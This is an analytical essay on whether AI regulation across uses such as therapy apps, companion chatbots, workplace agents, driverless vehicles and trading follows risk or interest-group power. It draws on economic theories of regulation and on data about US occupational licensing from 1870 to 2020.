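# Does regulation of AI uses follow interest group power or risk?

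## The claim and the measurements needed to test it

Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) differs sharply between uses, and scholars explain such differences in two main ways. On the public interest account, regulation responds to harms that markets fail to prevent, so the most dangerous uses should have the strictest rules. On the interest group account, regulation depends more on the organised power of the people and firms it affects than on risk. Economists and political scientists have debated the two accounts for decades, mostly for industries such as railroads, trucking and airlines.

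Regulation already varies across AI uses. Since August 2025, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* has barred anyone from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed human conducts it. Companion chatbots, which keep up a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations, must meet safety duties in twelve states, according to the lawyers Tobey, Carr and Atleson in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, face few rules of their own when companies run them internally to send email, process refunds or write code. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) grades how fully various legal regimes cover each layer of an AI system, from 0 where no provision applies to 3 where a specific, enforceable duty does. It gives the agent layer 0 under both the European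 Union's AI Act and India's data protection law.

AI agents have few rules of their own, but general laws still apply to them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) sorts agents by what they do and lists the general laws that each activity triggers. Timing may also explain part of the gap, since the EU adopted its AI Act before agents came into wide use (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The difference in law still needs explaining. The same language model can sit inside a therapy app, a companion chatbot and an office agent, so the technology alone cannot account for it.

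### Three versions of the claim

The claim that interest groups drive regulation can mean different things. On the strongest version, power alone decides how strictly the law treats an activity, so the activity's danger adds nothing to a prediction once we know who has organised and what they want. The economist George Stigler came close to this in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), where he wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly to benefit it. He conceded that some rules, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, plainly hurt the industry they cover, but he thought these were exceptions that the same theory could explain.

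In a more moderate version of the claim, the risk of an AI use determines how much regulation is justified, and interest group power makes the actual rule stricter or looser than that. Two equally dangerous uses could then face different rules because one has organised opponents and the other has organised supporters, but a very dangerous use would still tend to face stricter rules than a harmless one.

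In the most modest version of the claim, risk determines how strict a law is overall, and interest group power affects only the details. Groups would influence whether the law requires a licence or a safety test, who can sue under it, and which products get a carve-out (a clause that exempts a product, firm or use from the law).

A rough equation helps to keep these apart. Let B stand for the burden of a rule, H for the hazard of the activity, and P for the net power of organised groups, positive when they want heavier rules and negative when they want lighter ones:

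B = aH + bP

If power alone decides, a, the weight on risk, is zero. On the moderate version, both a and b, the weight on power, are above zero. On the modest version, b is close to zero, and power affects only features of the law that B, the measure of burden, leaves out. On the pure public interest account, b is zero and those features follow risk too. The equation is only a sketch, since neither burden nor power has a natural unit. The moderate and modest versions are also hard to separate, because a carve-out that covers most of a market lowers the burden on most of that market, whatever the rest of the statute requires.

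Whether power shaped a rule is a separate question from whether the rule does harm. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, grade regulatory capture, the steering of rules or regulators toward the interests of a particular group, by its damage. They call capture strong when the public would do better with no regulation or a complete replacement, and weak when special interests reduce a rule's benefits but the public is still better off with it than without it. A rule written entirely to suit an industry could therefore still benefit the public and count as weakly captured. So proof that a rule saves lives does not refute the claim that power shaped it.

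Testing any version of the claim requires separate measurements of the rule's burden, the activity's hazard, and the power of the interest groups involved.

### Burden

Regulatory burden is the expense, delay, staffing needs and limits on activity that a rule imposes on those it covers. Without a burden estimate for every law, rules can be ranked by type, and four levels are enough for most AI rules. The lightest is disclosure, such as the requirement in all twelve companion chatbot laws that providers tell users they are talking to an AI. Duties of conduct are heavier because they govern how a product behaves while it stays on sale. The same twelve laws require operators to detect users who express suicidal thoughts and refer them to crisis services. The third level is a required human sign-off or licence, as in Illinois, where a therapist must review and approve any treatment plan that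 AI drafts. The heaviest is prohibition, such as the Illinois rule that therapists may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients.

The ranking is ordinal, so it doesn't show how far apart the rules are, and its order can mislead about how much a rule could cost a company. An Illinois violation carries a civil penalty of up to $10,000. New York's newest companion chatbot law takes effect on January 1, and Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that its penalties could include shutting a chatbot down and destroying its data. A company might reasonably fear the New York law more, even though it bans only listed features, and only for users under 18.

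Burden also has to be measured by use rather than by program. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) notes that most of the companion laws exempt customer service tools, business productivity software and companies' internal systems. The same model can therefore be subject to conduct duties as a companion but not as an office assistant. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills across 37 states this year. That count indicates how much attention legislators pay to chatbots, but it is a poor measure of burden because bills that never pass impose no duties.

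### Hazard

Hazard is the measurement most likely to distort a comparison. Measured hazard is recorded harm per unit of use, such as deaths per mile or per user. Underlying hazard is the harm an activity would cause without its present rules. The two can differ greatly, since an activity may look safe because the law controls it. The invented figures below illustrate the problem.

| Invented activity | Rule in force | Deaths per million users without the rule | Deaths per million users with the rule |
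|---|---|---|---|
| A | Licence | 100 | 5 |
| B | Disclosure | 10 | 10 |
| C | Licence | 5 | 5 |

A researcher who looks up accident records finds only the last column. Without regulation, activity A would be ten times as dangerous as activity B, but A's licence prevents 95 deaths for every million users. So the records show B as twice as deadly as A, even though B has the lighter rule, which could be mistaken for strong evidence that something other than risk is at work. A and C have the same rule and the same safety record, but A's licence saves lives, as a public interest theorist would hope, while C's saves nobody and may serve mainly the people who hold one. A strict rule on an activity with a good safety record therefore doesn't show, by itself, whether the rule follows risk or interest group power.

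To tell A from C, a researcher needs an estimate of the missing column, harm without the rule. It may come from harm before the rule was adopted, or from harm in a neighbouring state that never adopted it. If a state dropped both licences, deaths in A would rise from 5 toward 100 per million, while deaths in C would stay at 5. Real comparisons are less clear, because a state that drops a licence may differ in other ways from one that keeps it.

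Unless a rule itself causes harm, an activity would be at least as dangerous without the rule as its safety record under the rule shows. An activity with a bad safety record under light rules is therefore dangerous, and its light treatment needs an explanation. Such cases are better evidence for the interest group account than strictly regulated activities with good safety records, which may be safe because of the rules. They are still not conclusive. Lawmakers may leave a dangerous activity alone because no rule they know of would reduce the harm much, or because people value the activity enough to accept the risk.

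For AI, the gap between the two hazards may be narrower than in older industries because the rules are so new. Nine of the twelve companion chatbot laws take effect only in 2027, so harm recorded before then comes mostly from a period of light regulation. But companies' own safeguards and the threat of lawsuits also reduce recorded harm. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 over harm to children and deception of adults. And a few years without a catastrophe provide very little evidence about a danger that might strike once in fifty years.

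### Group power

Measurements of power usually start with the size of each member's stake. A concentrated interest is a small group whose members each have a large stake in a rule, which gives them reason to organise. A diffuse interest is a large group whose members each have a small stake, so few act. Stigler's example was the quota system that limited oil imports into the United States. He estimated that it cost Americans $5 billion or more a year in higher prices, which comes to about $25 for each of some 200 million people, too little for most of them to lobby over. He thought $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the oil industry just as much, and that sum, divided among a limited number of companies, is large enough to justify hiring lobbyists. He also thought that a direct and informed public vote would have rejected the quotas.

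A stake gives a group a motive, but its members must also organise and act, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that. An article in ProMarket lists the lack of metrics for identifying capture among the obstacles to preventing it. Researchers instead use proxies such as lobbying budgets, campaign donations or the number of firms in an industry, each of which misses some of what makes a group effective.

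The worst mistake is to infer a group's power from the fact that it gains from a rule. Almost every rule makes somebody richer, so this method will almost always find a powerful group to credit. Carpenter and Moss find this habit throughout the research on capture and trace it to Stigler, who held that the intended effects of a policy should be deduced from its actual effects. They argue that anyone who alleges capture should first offer a model of the public interest that evidence could overturn, then show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have caused an appreciable part of the move. This standard is hard to meet. They consider the old federal controls on airline entry the closest American case, but even there they regard proof of the industry's causal role as elusive.

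That standard is meant for accusations about a single rule or agency. A claim about the pattern across many uses can be tested with less evidence, provided that researchers measure power independently of the rules they want to explain, preferably as it stood before those rules existed.

### Which way power pushes

The presence of powerful groups around an activity does not show whether its rules will be strict or lax. Some firms use their influence to shield their own product. Carpenter and Moss call the result corrosive capture when it weakens rules in ways that harm the public interest, and they think it explains more of the recent alarm about capture than the older worry about barriers to entry does. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes a possible AI case from March 2026. Five of six similar state chatbot bills exempted chatbots housed within another service, a clause that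 could have spared Google and Meta. Google had publicly supported three of the six bills, though the reporting does not establish who wrote the clause. Such a clause would also put a company whose only product is a chatbot under duties that its larger rivals escaped.

Interest groups can also seek rules that burden their competitors. Stigler observed that butter producers wanted to suppress margarine, and that building unions used building codes against labour-saving materials. The Illinois AI therapy law may partly be an example of this. Its stated purpose, as quoted in National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025), is to protect patients from unqualified AI products and to protect the jobs of the state's behavioral health providers. That purpose fits both the risk and interest group accounts of regulation, which is why stated purposes do little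 to show which account is right.

Stigler's study of truck weight limits in the early 1930s shows how to combine the measurements. Railroads were losing freight to trucks and wanted low limits, while farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. Stigler measured the burden by the legal weight limit in each of the 48 states. He measured the strength of the interests by the number of farm trucks and the average length of a railroad haul, since trucks competed with trains mainly over short distances. The share of good roads was his rough measure of the damage heavy trucks would do. For four-wheel trucks, the three factors explained about half of the variation between states. Limits were about 2,900 pounds higher for each additional 100 miles of average rail haul, and about 2,600 pounds higher for each additional ten percentage points of good road. Interests and hazard both mattered, which fits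 the moderate version of the claim better than it fits Stigler's own summary of the theory. For six-wheel trucks, the factors explained only about a quarter of the variation, and the link with road quality was too weak to distinguish from chance. Stigler also admitted that good roads might be as much a result of heavy trucking as a reason to permit it.

Texas and Louisiana offered a cleaner comparison because they capped the load at 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations and at 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. A truck does the same damage to a road however many stations it serves, so hazard cannot explain the difference. Competition with the railroad can explain it, because only trucks that ran between stations took freight from the railroad.

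## Theories of regulation and what they predict for AI uses

### Why some groups organise

The railroads of Texas and Louisiana were few, and each stood to lose much freight to trucks. The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why such groups tend to act, while much larger groups with more at stake overall often do nothing. A favourable law benefits every member of a group, including those who did nothing to win it, so each member does best by letting the others pay for the campaign. Economists call this free riding.

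Suppose a rule would be worth $30 million to an industry and a campaign for it costs $2 million. If three firms share the gain equally, each gets $10 million, so any one of them would profit even if it paid for the whole campaign. If 30,000 firms share it, each gets $1,000, and none will spend $2 million for that. Even paying an equal share of the cost, about $67, looks like a waste to a firm that expects its contribution to make no difference to whether the campaign succeeds.

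Olson argued that large groups sometimes organise, either because an organisation can compel people to join or because it offers something that only members can have. The American Medical Association, for example, gave doctors journals and help with malpractice suits, and its lobbying was a by-product of an organisation they joined for other reasons. Stigler traced the idea to the economist Thomas Moore and observed in 1971 that nobody had tested it. If it is right, a profession with an existing association can use it to lobby against a new technology with little extra effort, while people newly affected by the technology, such as the parents of children who use chatbots, have to build an organisation first.

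Small groups can also be weak because they have few votes. In a chapter on AI, *Regulating AI* (2025), the political economist Steven Callander names four sources of a group's power: the votes it can deliver, the public's sympathy for it, its money, and whether its votes lie where the electoral system makes them count. Farmers had the votes, but they were numerous and scattered, which should have made them weak by Olson's reasoning. Yet Stigler found looser truck limits in states with more trucks on farms. He suggested that a political party organises the members of an industry when there are very many of them, and he admitted that economists had no satisfactory theory of how groups behave.

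### What industries want from the state

Stigler took from Olson the conclusion that compact groups of producers will usually beat unorganised consumers, according to ProMarket (2021). He expected an industry to seek up to four things from the state: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that hold back substitute products or help complementary ones, and fixed prices. Cash attracts new firms to the industry until little is left for each, which Stigler thought was why oil refiners preferred import quotas to a subsidy.

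Control over entry has no such drawback, and Stigler's general hypothesis was that every industry or occupation with enough political power would seek it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. The number of federally licensed trucking carriers in operation fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959, although the freight they hauled grew immensely and thousands of new firms applied.

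Stigler argues that politicians grant such favours because an industry can offer votes and money in return, while the people who bear the cost rarely notice it. Voters choose a representative who decides on hundreds of policies, so someone who dislikes oil quotas, farm subsidies and airport subsidies has one vote to cast against all of them. Each of those industries, however, will work to defeat a politician who threatens its own programme.

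An industry or occupation finds it harder to win favourable regulation when its opponents are organised. When an occupation serves the general public, each customer loses too little from a licensing law to fight it, but when it works for a few large employers, they will probably resist. Stigler also doubted that junior business executives in one state could gain much by organising, since companies would recruit elsewhere. Office workers who fear replacement by AI are in a similar position.

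Even an industry that succeeds in shaping its regulation doesn't get exactly the rules that its largest firms would choose, because small firms have votes too. The original oil import quotas were 11.4 percent of daily input for the smallest refiners and 3.8 percent for the largest. By the same reasoning, if AI developers shaped a law, start-ups would probably win some concessions in it.

Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, judged the economists' version of capture theory the most promising available but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the evidence for it. Fifty years after Stigler's article appeared, an essay in ProMarket defended its contributions but listed five core weaknesses, starting with overclaiming.

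### Politicians who balance groups

If an industry simply got the regulation it wanted, regulated prices would be as high as a monopolist's. They are usually lower, and the economist Sam Peltzman explained why in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). In his model, a politician who wants the largest possible majority sets the price, weighing producers, who want it high, against consumers, who want it low.

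In a hypothetical market, each unit costs $20 to make, and buyers would take 100 units at a price of zero and one fewer for every dollar added. Competition would hold the price at $20, and a monopolist would charge $60. Raising the price from $20 to $21 gives producers $79 and costs buyers $79.50, so a politician who values producers' support only slightly more than buyers' will allow it. Raising it from $59 to $60 gives producers $1 and costs buyers $40.50, so even a politician close to the industry would hesitate to allow it. The price settles between $20 and $60, at the point where one more dollar would lose as much support among buyers as it would win among producers.

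Peltzman predicted from this that regulators would lean toward producers in recessions and toward consumers in booms, and that the industries with the most to gain from regulation would be those close to full competition or monopoly. For AI, the theory implies that most rules will be compromises. A law that gives one side everything it asked for suggests that the other side had almost no political weight.

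Peltzman has since pointed out that rules that improve health or safety on balance can still restrict competition. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), his examples include American drug approval, whose costs large companies bear more easily than small innovators do, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, whose costs led many smaller banks to exit.

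### Wilson's four kinds of politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson doubted that any single pattern covered all regulation. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), which he edited, he sorted laws by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many.

| | Costs fall on a few | Costs fall on many |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits go to a few | Interest group politics: organised sides fight each other, as unions and employers did over workplace safety | Client politics: the beneficiaries meet little resistance, as with federal controls on airline entry |
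| Benefits go to many | Entrepreneurial politics: someone has to rouse the public, as Ralph Nader did over car safety in the 1960s | Majoritarian politics: neither side organises much, as with the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 |

Stigler's theory describes client politics well. It has most trouble explaining entrepreneurial politics, where a law imposes heavy costs on a small, well-organised industry to benefit a scattered public. Olson's reasoning suggests that such laws should hardly ever pass, but Congress passed many in the 1960s and 1970s. Wilson argued that a skilled campaigner can use a scandal or crisis to put the industry on the defensive before it can block the law. Theories of fear and publicity develop that explanation.

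The table is easier to apply after a law has passed than before. The Illinois ban on AI therapy has two purposes, so it could count as client politics that benefits therapists or as entrepreneurial politics that benefits patients. Scholars who can choose either description can fit almost any law into the scheme, so they have to classify a proposal before they know its outcome.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

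Both descriptions of the Illinois law may be correct. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes how campaigners with moral aims and businesses with financial ones come to support the same rule. Baptists backed laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers backed them because the laws removed their legal competition. The Baptists gave the laws a public justification that the bootleggers could not have supplied.

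Yandle, who later ran the staff of the Federal Trade Commission, reviewed proposed regulations for the federal government in the 1970s. He expected regulators to know no economics and companies to hate expensive rules. But many regulators knew quite a bit of economics, and some companies worried that he would succeed in getting rid of the rules. He concluded that industry and labour often want protection from competition, technological change and losses, and that regulators prefer simple, uniform rules because these are easier to enforce and leave less room for mistakes.

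The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, applies the idea to AI by casting safety advocates as the Baptists and large AI developers as the bootleggers, who would support demanding rules because smaller rivals could not afford to comply. The institute presents this as a rational strategy for developers under competitive pressure, but documents no law that they obtained this way. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who is also wary of AI regulation, disagrees about the motive. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he writes that technology companies have been remarkably unlikely to lobby for barriers against competitors in recent decades. He expects more trouble from the professions and industries that AI threatens.

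Yandle also explained how such a coalition can break up. New technology can leave businesses worse off under the rules that once protected them, as when microwave and satellite links opened opportunities that regulation barred telephone companies from pursuing. Professionals who now want AI kept out of their field may come to welcome it once they can earn more by using it than by excluding it.

### How much extra weight organised groups get

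These theories identify who will press for a rule, but they don't measure how far the pressure can move policy away from what is best for the public. The model in *Protection For Sale* (Grossman and Helpman, 1992) measures this for tariffs and other trade policies, and economists have since used it for many other kinds of policy.

In the model, each organised group tells the government how much it will contribute under every policy the government might choose. The government cares about both contributions and the general welfare, and it picks the policy it likes best. Let ψ be the weight it puts on a dollar of general welfare compared with a dollar of contributions. A group that would gain one more dollar from a policy offers one more dollar for it. The government therefore acts as if a dollar gained by an organised group has a weight of 1 + ψ, with 1 for the contribution and ψ for the general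 welfare, while a dollar gained by anyone else has a weight of ψ.

The result also holds if politicians do not openly invite offers. Voss and Schopf (2016), in *Special Interest Politics*, show that the government chooses the same policy if it negotiates with all the groups together, although the groups may pay different amounts.

Suppose ψ is 0.5, and a rule would make an organised group gain 10 and everyone else lose 25, for a net loss to society of 15. The government weighs the gain as 1.5 × 10 = 15 and the loss as 0.5 × 25 = 12.5, so the rule passes. It would pass with any loss below 30, three times the gain, because 0.5 × 30 = 15. For any ψ, the group can impose a loss of up to (1 + ψ)/ψ times its gain.

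The rule becomes much harder to pass if even a few of the losers organise, because each unit of loss that falls on an organised loser counts as 1.5 instead of 0.5. If the people who bear 2.5 of the 25 units of loss organise, the weighted loss rises to 15 and the rule no longer has an advantage. If everyone on both sides were organised, all the weights would be equal and the rule would fail, because its losses are greater than its gains.

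The same weights can also block a useful safety rule. If a rule would cost an organised industry 10 and save a scattered public 25, the government counts the cost as 15 and the benefit as 12.5 and does not adopt it. The rule would pass only if the benefit exceeded 30.

ψ corresponds to a divided by b in the rough equation B = aH + bP. If ψ is zero, only organised groups count, as in the strongest version of the interest group claim. As ψ rises, policy approaches what is best for everyone, and interest groups can change only decisions where gains and losses nearly balance. The debate therefore depends partly on the size of ψ, which economists have estimated for trade policy.

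Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale*, compared American import barriers across manufacturing industries in 1983, using data on political contributions to decide which industries were organised. The pattern of protection broadly fitted the model, but the estimated weights were 0.98 on welfare and 0.02 on contributions, so ψ, the ratio of the first to the second, is about 49. For India, Dutoit, Grether and Olarreaga estimated that the government gave contributions a third of the weight it gave to welfare, so ψ is about 3.

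| ψ | Source | Largest loss to others if an organised group gains 10 | Price in the invented market above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Invented example | 30 | $52 |
| 3 | Indian trade policy (Dutoit and colleagues) | 13.3 | $36 |
| 49 | American import barriers, 1983 (Goldberg and Maggi) | 10.2 | about $22 |

The last column applies the same weights to the market with a competitive price of $20 and a monopoly price of $60, assuming that only producers have organised. Producers get most of what they want when ψ is 0.5 and almost nothing when it is 49.

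The American estimate counts against the strongest version of the claim, though Goldberg and Maggi could also reject the idea that the government cared only about welfare. Their method may not be a strong test of the model. *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?* (Imai, Katayama and Krishna, 2006) simulated a simpler world in which organised industries got protection when imports surged, and the standard method still produced estimates that seemed to support Grossman and Helpman. An industry can also sway politicians without contributions, through jobs in their districts or expert advice, and so could have much more power than a weight of 0.02 suggests. Economists have applied the approach beyond trade, including to a model of occupational licensing in *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, but an estimate from import barriers in 1983 is weak evidence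 about ψ for AI rules today.

### Two arguments about AI

Callander thinks AI companies will gain political strength as lawmakers learn which rules to make. Most harms of a new technology become visible only when many people use it, so a careful policymaker has reason to wait. But wide use also gives the industry more money, employees and customers. By the time the policymaker knows which rules to make, the industry may be strong enough to block them. Callander calls this a race, and points to cryptocurrency companies, which became the largest political contributors in the 2024 American elections.

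He expects the first companies to also use their political strength against later rivals, by lobbying for technical standards that suit their own approach. New companies would then copy that approach to protect themselves, and better alternatives might go unexplored. His remedies include giving authority over AI to an independent agency early, preferably a new one. They also include keeping the richest parts of the industry in separate firms from the parts that have many jobs and a message the public likes.

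Callander's chapter is a short theoretical sketch without data. Its argument depends on commercial success turning into political power, though he acknowledges that the two do not grow in proportion. An industry could become richer and less popular at the same time, and he lists popularity among the sources of a group's power.

The race is also hard to detect from a lack of rules. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold note that a government may leave AI alone because it thinks the harms are low, because companies have captured it, or because enforcement would cost too much. Inaction while the harms are still unclear fits both the interest group and public interest accounts. Inaction once the harms are clear and an affordable remedy exists would be better evidence that the industry had won the race.

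Ball worries about the agency itself in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, an essay he wrote while California was considering SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most expensive AI models. The bill would have created a Frontier Model Division to receive safety paperwork from developers. Ball asks the reader to imagine that the catastrophes the division was meant to prevent never happen, and that its staff need another way to prove their worth. In this scenario, parents also start to teach their children at home with AI, public schools lose pupils, and teachers' unions complain to legislators.

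The division has no authority over education, but it regulates the models that the parents are using. Under pressure from legislators who control its budget, it re-reads the developer's safety paperwork and decides that the assurances are inadequate. It sends letters and subpoenas and perhaps files a lawsuit, and the legislature rewards it with more staff and wider powers. Ball says that any well-connected group could take the place of the teachers. His 2025 paper calls a central AI regulator a legal chokepoint, where schools, lawyers, healthcare companies, banks and media companies could lobby for obstacles, such as a rule that a licensed human must review AI output that competes with the work of licensed professionals.

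A reader commented below the essay that having no regulator could be worse. The reader imagined a scandal, such as a teacher using AI to hide the abuse of students. In the reader's view, an existing agency would make small concessions so that politicians could show they had responded. Without an agency, politicians would write a new law during the panic. It would probably be broader and worse, and the same interest groups would try to influence it. This resembles Wilson's entrepreneurial politics, except that a scandal prompts the law instead of a patient campaign. The reply assumes that a modest agency would satisfy politicians after a scandal, but they could just as easily expand its powers.

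Nobody has tested Ball's scenario, because California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The Illinois therapy law weakens one part of it, since the state required human sign-off through an ordinary statute, without a regulator of AI models. Ball accepts that legislatures are the right place for such fights, so his remaining claim is that a central regulator would make protection easier to get and harder for the public to see.

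Callander and Ball give opposite advice about an early agency largely because they expect different groups to dominate it. Callander worries most about the AI industry, and Ball about the people AI would replace. Each may be right about some uses. AI's makers face little resistance where it threatens no organised group, but where it competes with an established profession, they face an opponent with more political experience.

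### Predictions for five uses

To make predictions, the interest group account needs a fixed definition of a powerful group. Here, a group is powerful if its members have large individual stakes and it was organised before the AI use appeared. If only the supporters of heavier rules have organised, the account predicts a required human sign-off or a prohibition. If only the opponents have, it predicts disclosure at most, or wide exemptions. If both have, it predicts a compromise that varies from place to place with each side's strength.

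The public interest account predicts heavier rules where people cannot protect themselves, because they cannot judge the product or the harm falls on outsiders who never chose it. Nobody has reliable figures for how hazardous these five uses are, so this column is based on who would bear the harm and whether they could foresee it. Both columns cover rules that apply because an activity uses AI, in addition to general law.

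A few large companies make consumer chatbots and millions of people use them, so the interest group account predicts light rules with exemptions for the biggest companies. The public interest account predicts duties of conduct, especially toward children, who cannot judge the product. Twelve states already impose such duties on companion chatbots. These laws count against the interest group prediction unless their exemptions cover most of the market.

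AI in licensed professions is the clearest case of client politics. The Illinois law matches the interest group prediction, but a match with a known law is weak evidence, so low-risk tasks provide a better test. If professional associations drive the rules, a simple will or a routine form should need a professional's approval just as a prescription does, whereas if risk drives them, only the prescription should need it.

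Drivers' unions want a human on board driverless vehicles, while vehicle makers and freight companies want to save the wages. Either account could explain strict rules. The interest group account predicts that the rules will be strictest where unions are strongest, whatever the crash records show, while the public interest account predicts that they will loosen everywhere as the vehicles prove safer than human drivers.

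Workplace agents have the support of their makers and the employers who buy them, and most office workers have no union to oppose the agents, so the interest group account predicts light rules. The public interest account also predicts light rules where only the employer would suffer from a mistake, since the employer chose the agent and can replace it. The two accounts differ over agents that can harm outsiders, such as customers wrongly refused a refund.

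In automated trading, software places orders without a person approving each one. Trading firms and exchanges have large stakes and long experience of lobbying, while most investors who would suffer in a crash are scattered. The industry may still face organised opposition from some pension funds and other large investors that want tighter rules. The interest group account predicts rules that established firms already meet and that newcomers find expensive. The public interest account predicts stricter rules for firms that could spread more of their losses to the rest of the market.

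| AI use | Organised groups for heavier rules | Organised groups for lighter rules | Burden predicted by the interest group account | Burden predicted by the public interest account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbots | Child-safety charities, with small budgets | AI developers, large online platforms | Disclosure, with carve-outs for large platforms | Duties of conduct, stricter for children |
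| AI in licensed professions | Professional associations, licensing boards | AI developers, some hospitals and insurers | Human sign-off or prohibition, even for low-risk tasks | Human sign-off for dangerous tasks, disclosure for the rest |
| Driverless vehicles | Drivers' unions | Vehicle makers, freight and ride-hailing companies | Required human on board where unions are strong, light duties elsewhere | Licence based on safety tests, easing as crash records improve |
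| Workplace agents | Unions, in the few offices that have them | AI developers, large employers | None, or disclosure | Duties of conduct where agents can harm outsiders, otherwise none |
| Automated trading | Some pension funds and other large investors | Trading firms, exchanges | Disclosure and duties that established firms already meet | Duties of conduct for all, plus a licence for firms whose errors could spread |

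## Occupational licensing records from 1870 to 2020

American states have regulated jobs from surgery to hairdressing for about 150 years, including some whose workers had strong associations and others whose workers had none. That record allows a longer test of whether regulation follows interest group power or risk than any AI rule can. Nicholas Carollo, Jason Hicks, Andrew Karch and Morris Kleiner assembled it in *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, a working paper revised in June 2026. They describe it as the first study to relate licensing laws to the tasks of each job, the competition its workers face and the founding of their associations.

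The dataset gives the year each state or the federal government adopted rules for more than 250 occupations between 1870 and 2020. The researchers coded the laws by hand from the texts legislatures passed, and estimate that they cover over 90 percent of regulated jobs. The analysis covers only the 48 contiguous states and leaves out city ordinances, which cover under 5 percent of licensed workers. The share of Americans working in occupations that require a licence rose from about 6 percent in 1950 to 23 percent in 2020. If governments had adopted no new licences after 1950, growth in the occupations that already required one would have raised the share only to about 12 percent.

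### Licensing, certification and registration

States regulate jobs with three main tools, which differ in whom they keep out. Carollo and colleagues compared the tools states used for each job in 2020 with the job's tasks.

| Tool | Who may do the job | What the state requires | Jobs for which states tended to use it in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Anyone who notifies the state | No qualification | Risky but not complex |
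| Certification | Anyone, but only certified people may use the job title | Proof of competence, for the title only | Complex but not risky |
| Licensing | Licence holders only | Proof of competence, usually including an exam | Risky and complex |

The public interest account would predict this pattern. Certification helps customers who cannot judge a complex service, but it doesn't stop them from hiring someone dangerous. In an interview published by the Hoover Institution (2026), the law professor Rebecca Allensworth says certification would be enough for court reporters, because the lawyers who hire them know what they are buying and may prefer a cheaper transcript with some typing errors. Her interviewer, the economist Steven Davis, wants licences for ambulance crews, because a person having a heart attack can't compare certificates.

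However, states have moved toward licensing, the strictest form of regulation. More than half of the certification and registration policies in the dataset later became licences. States permanently repealed under 5 percent of all policies. Legislatures repealed only a fraction of those, and the rest ended through court decisions or built-in expiry dates. Many repeals came after the trade had almost disappeared, as with horseshoers and watchmakers. The interest group account explains the low repeal rate well, since licence holders have far more at stake than anyone else. But useful rules should also last, so the rate alone cannot show whether licensing follows interest group power or risk.

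Requirements can also change while a licence stays in force. Allensworth watched a board for drug and alcohol counsellors, whose required hours of supervised therapy had risen from about 1,500 in the 1990s to 3,000 and then 6,000. But the Institute for Justice (2023), a law firm that sues states over licensing rules, studied 102 lower-income occupations and found that nearly 20 percent of licences had become less burdensome since 2017. At least one state had dropped its licence for 14 of the occupations.

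### Turning job descriptions into a risk score

Carollo and colleagues estimated risk from what people in each job do rather than from accident counts, which licensing can itself lower. Their score, which they call criticality, combines three measures from O*NET, a survey of over 900 occupations sponsored by the US Department of Labor. The measures are how serious the consequences of an error would be, how free the worker is to make decisions, and how often the worker makes them.

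The survey is recent, while many of the laws are a century old, and workers may rate their job as risky because the state licenses it. To reduce both problems, the researchers converted each job's list of tasks into a string of numbers that represents its meaning, and fitted a statistical model that predicts the criticality score from those numbers. They then applied the model to task descriptions in the government's 1939 and 1977 job dictionaries. The 1939 score for barbers therefore depends on the tasks the dictionary listed for barbers and on how modern workers rate jobs with similar tasks.

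The scores have an average of zero, and one unit is one standard deviation, a typical distance from the average. In the survey answers, surgeons score 2.35 and barbers −0.30. In the scores predicted from the 2017 task lists, plumbers are at 0.19 and barbers at −1.27. Two more scores, built in the same way, measure task complexity and workers' contact with the public.

Criticality is a closer measure of underlying hazard than an accident count would be, but it doesn't include how often errors happen or how many of them a licence would prevent. Two of its three components describe independence at work, which a profession may gain partly through political strength. The law also helps decide which tasks belong to a job, as when a state lets only certain professions examine eyes.

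### Riskier jobs and their rules

The 2020 data cover 770 occupations in 48 states, or almost 37,000 state-occupation pairs. A job with a criticality score one standard deviation higher was about 7 percentage points more likely to have some form of regulation. The effect was the same size for complexity and about 9 points for contact with the public. The effect of criticality was 5.5 points among jobs in the same broad group, such as construction trades, and 5.6 points without healthcare. It was about 6 points in 1980 and 4 points in 1940.

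The three scores together account for nearly half of the variation between occupations in the share of workers who say they hold a licence. That is a lot for such simple measures, and it counts against the idea that states license jobs without regard to risk. Other factors, including errors in the scores, account for the rest.

States also regulated riskier jobs earlier. Lawyers, pharmacists and physicians were among the first to be regulated, and all had high criticality scores. Among occupations of about the same age, a score one standard deviation above average raised the chance that a state would regulate the job before the others in a given year by about 5 percentage points. Between 1900 and 1950, the average criticality of newly regulated jobs fell until they were no riskier than a typical job. The average then rose again and leveled off by the 1980s, partly because new and riskier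 occupations had appeared. With those new occupations accounted for, regulation continued to spread from riskier to less risky work after 1950.

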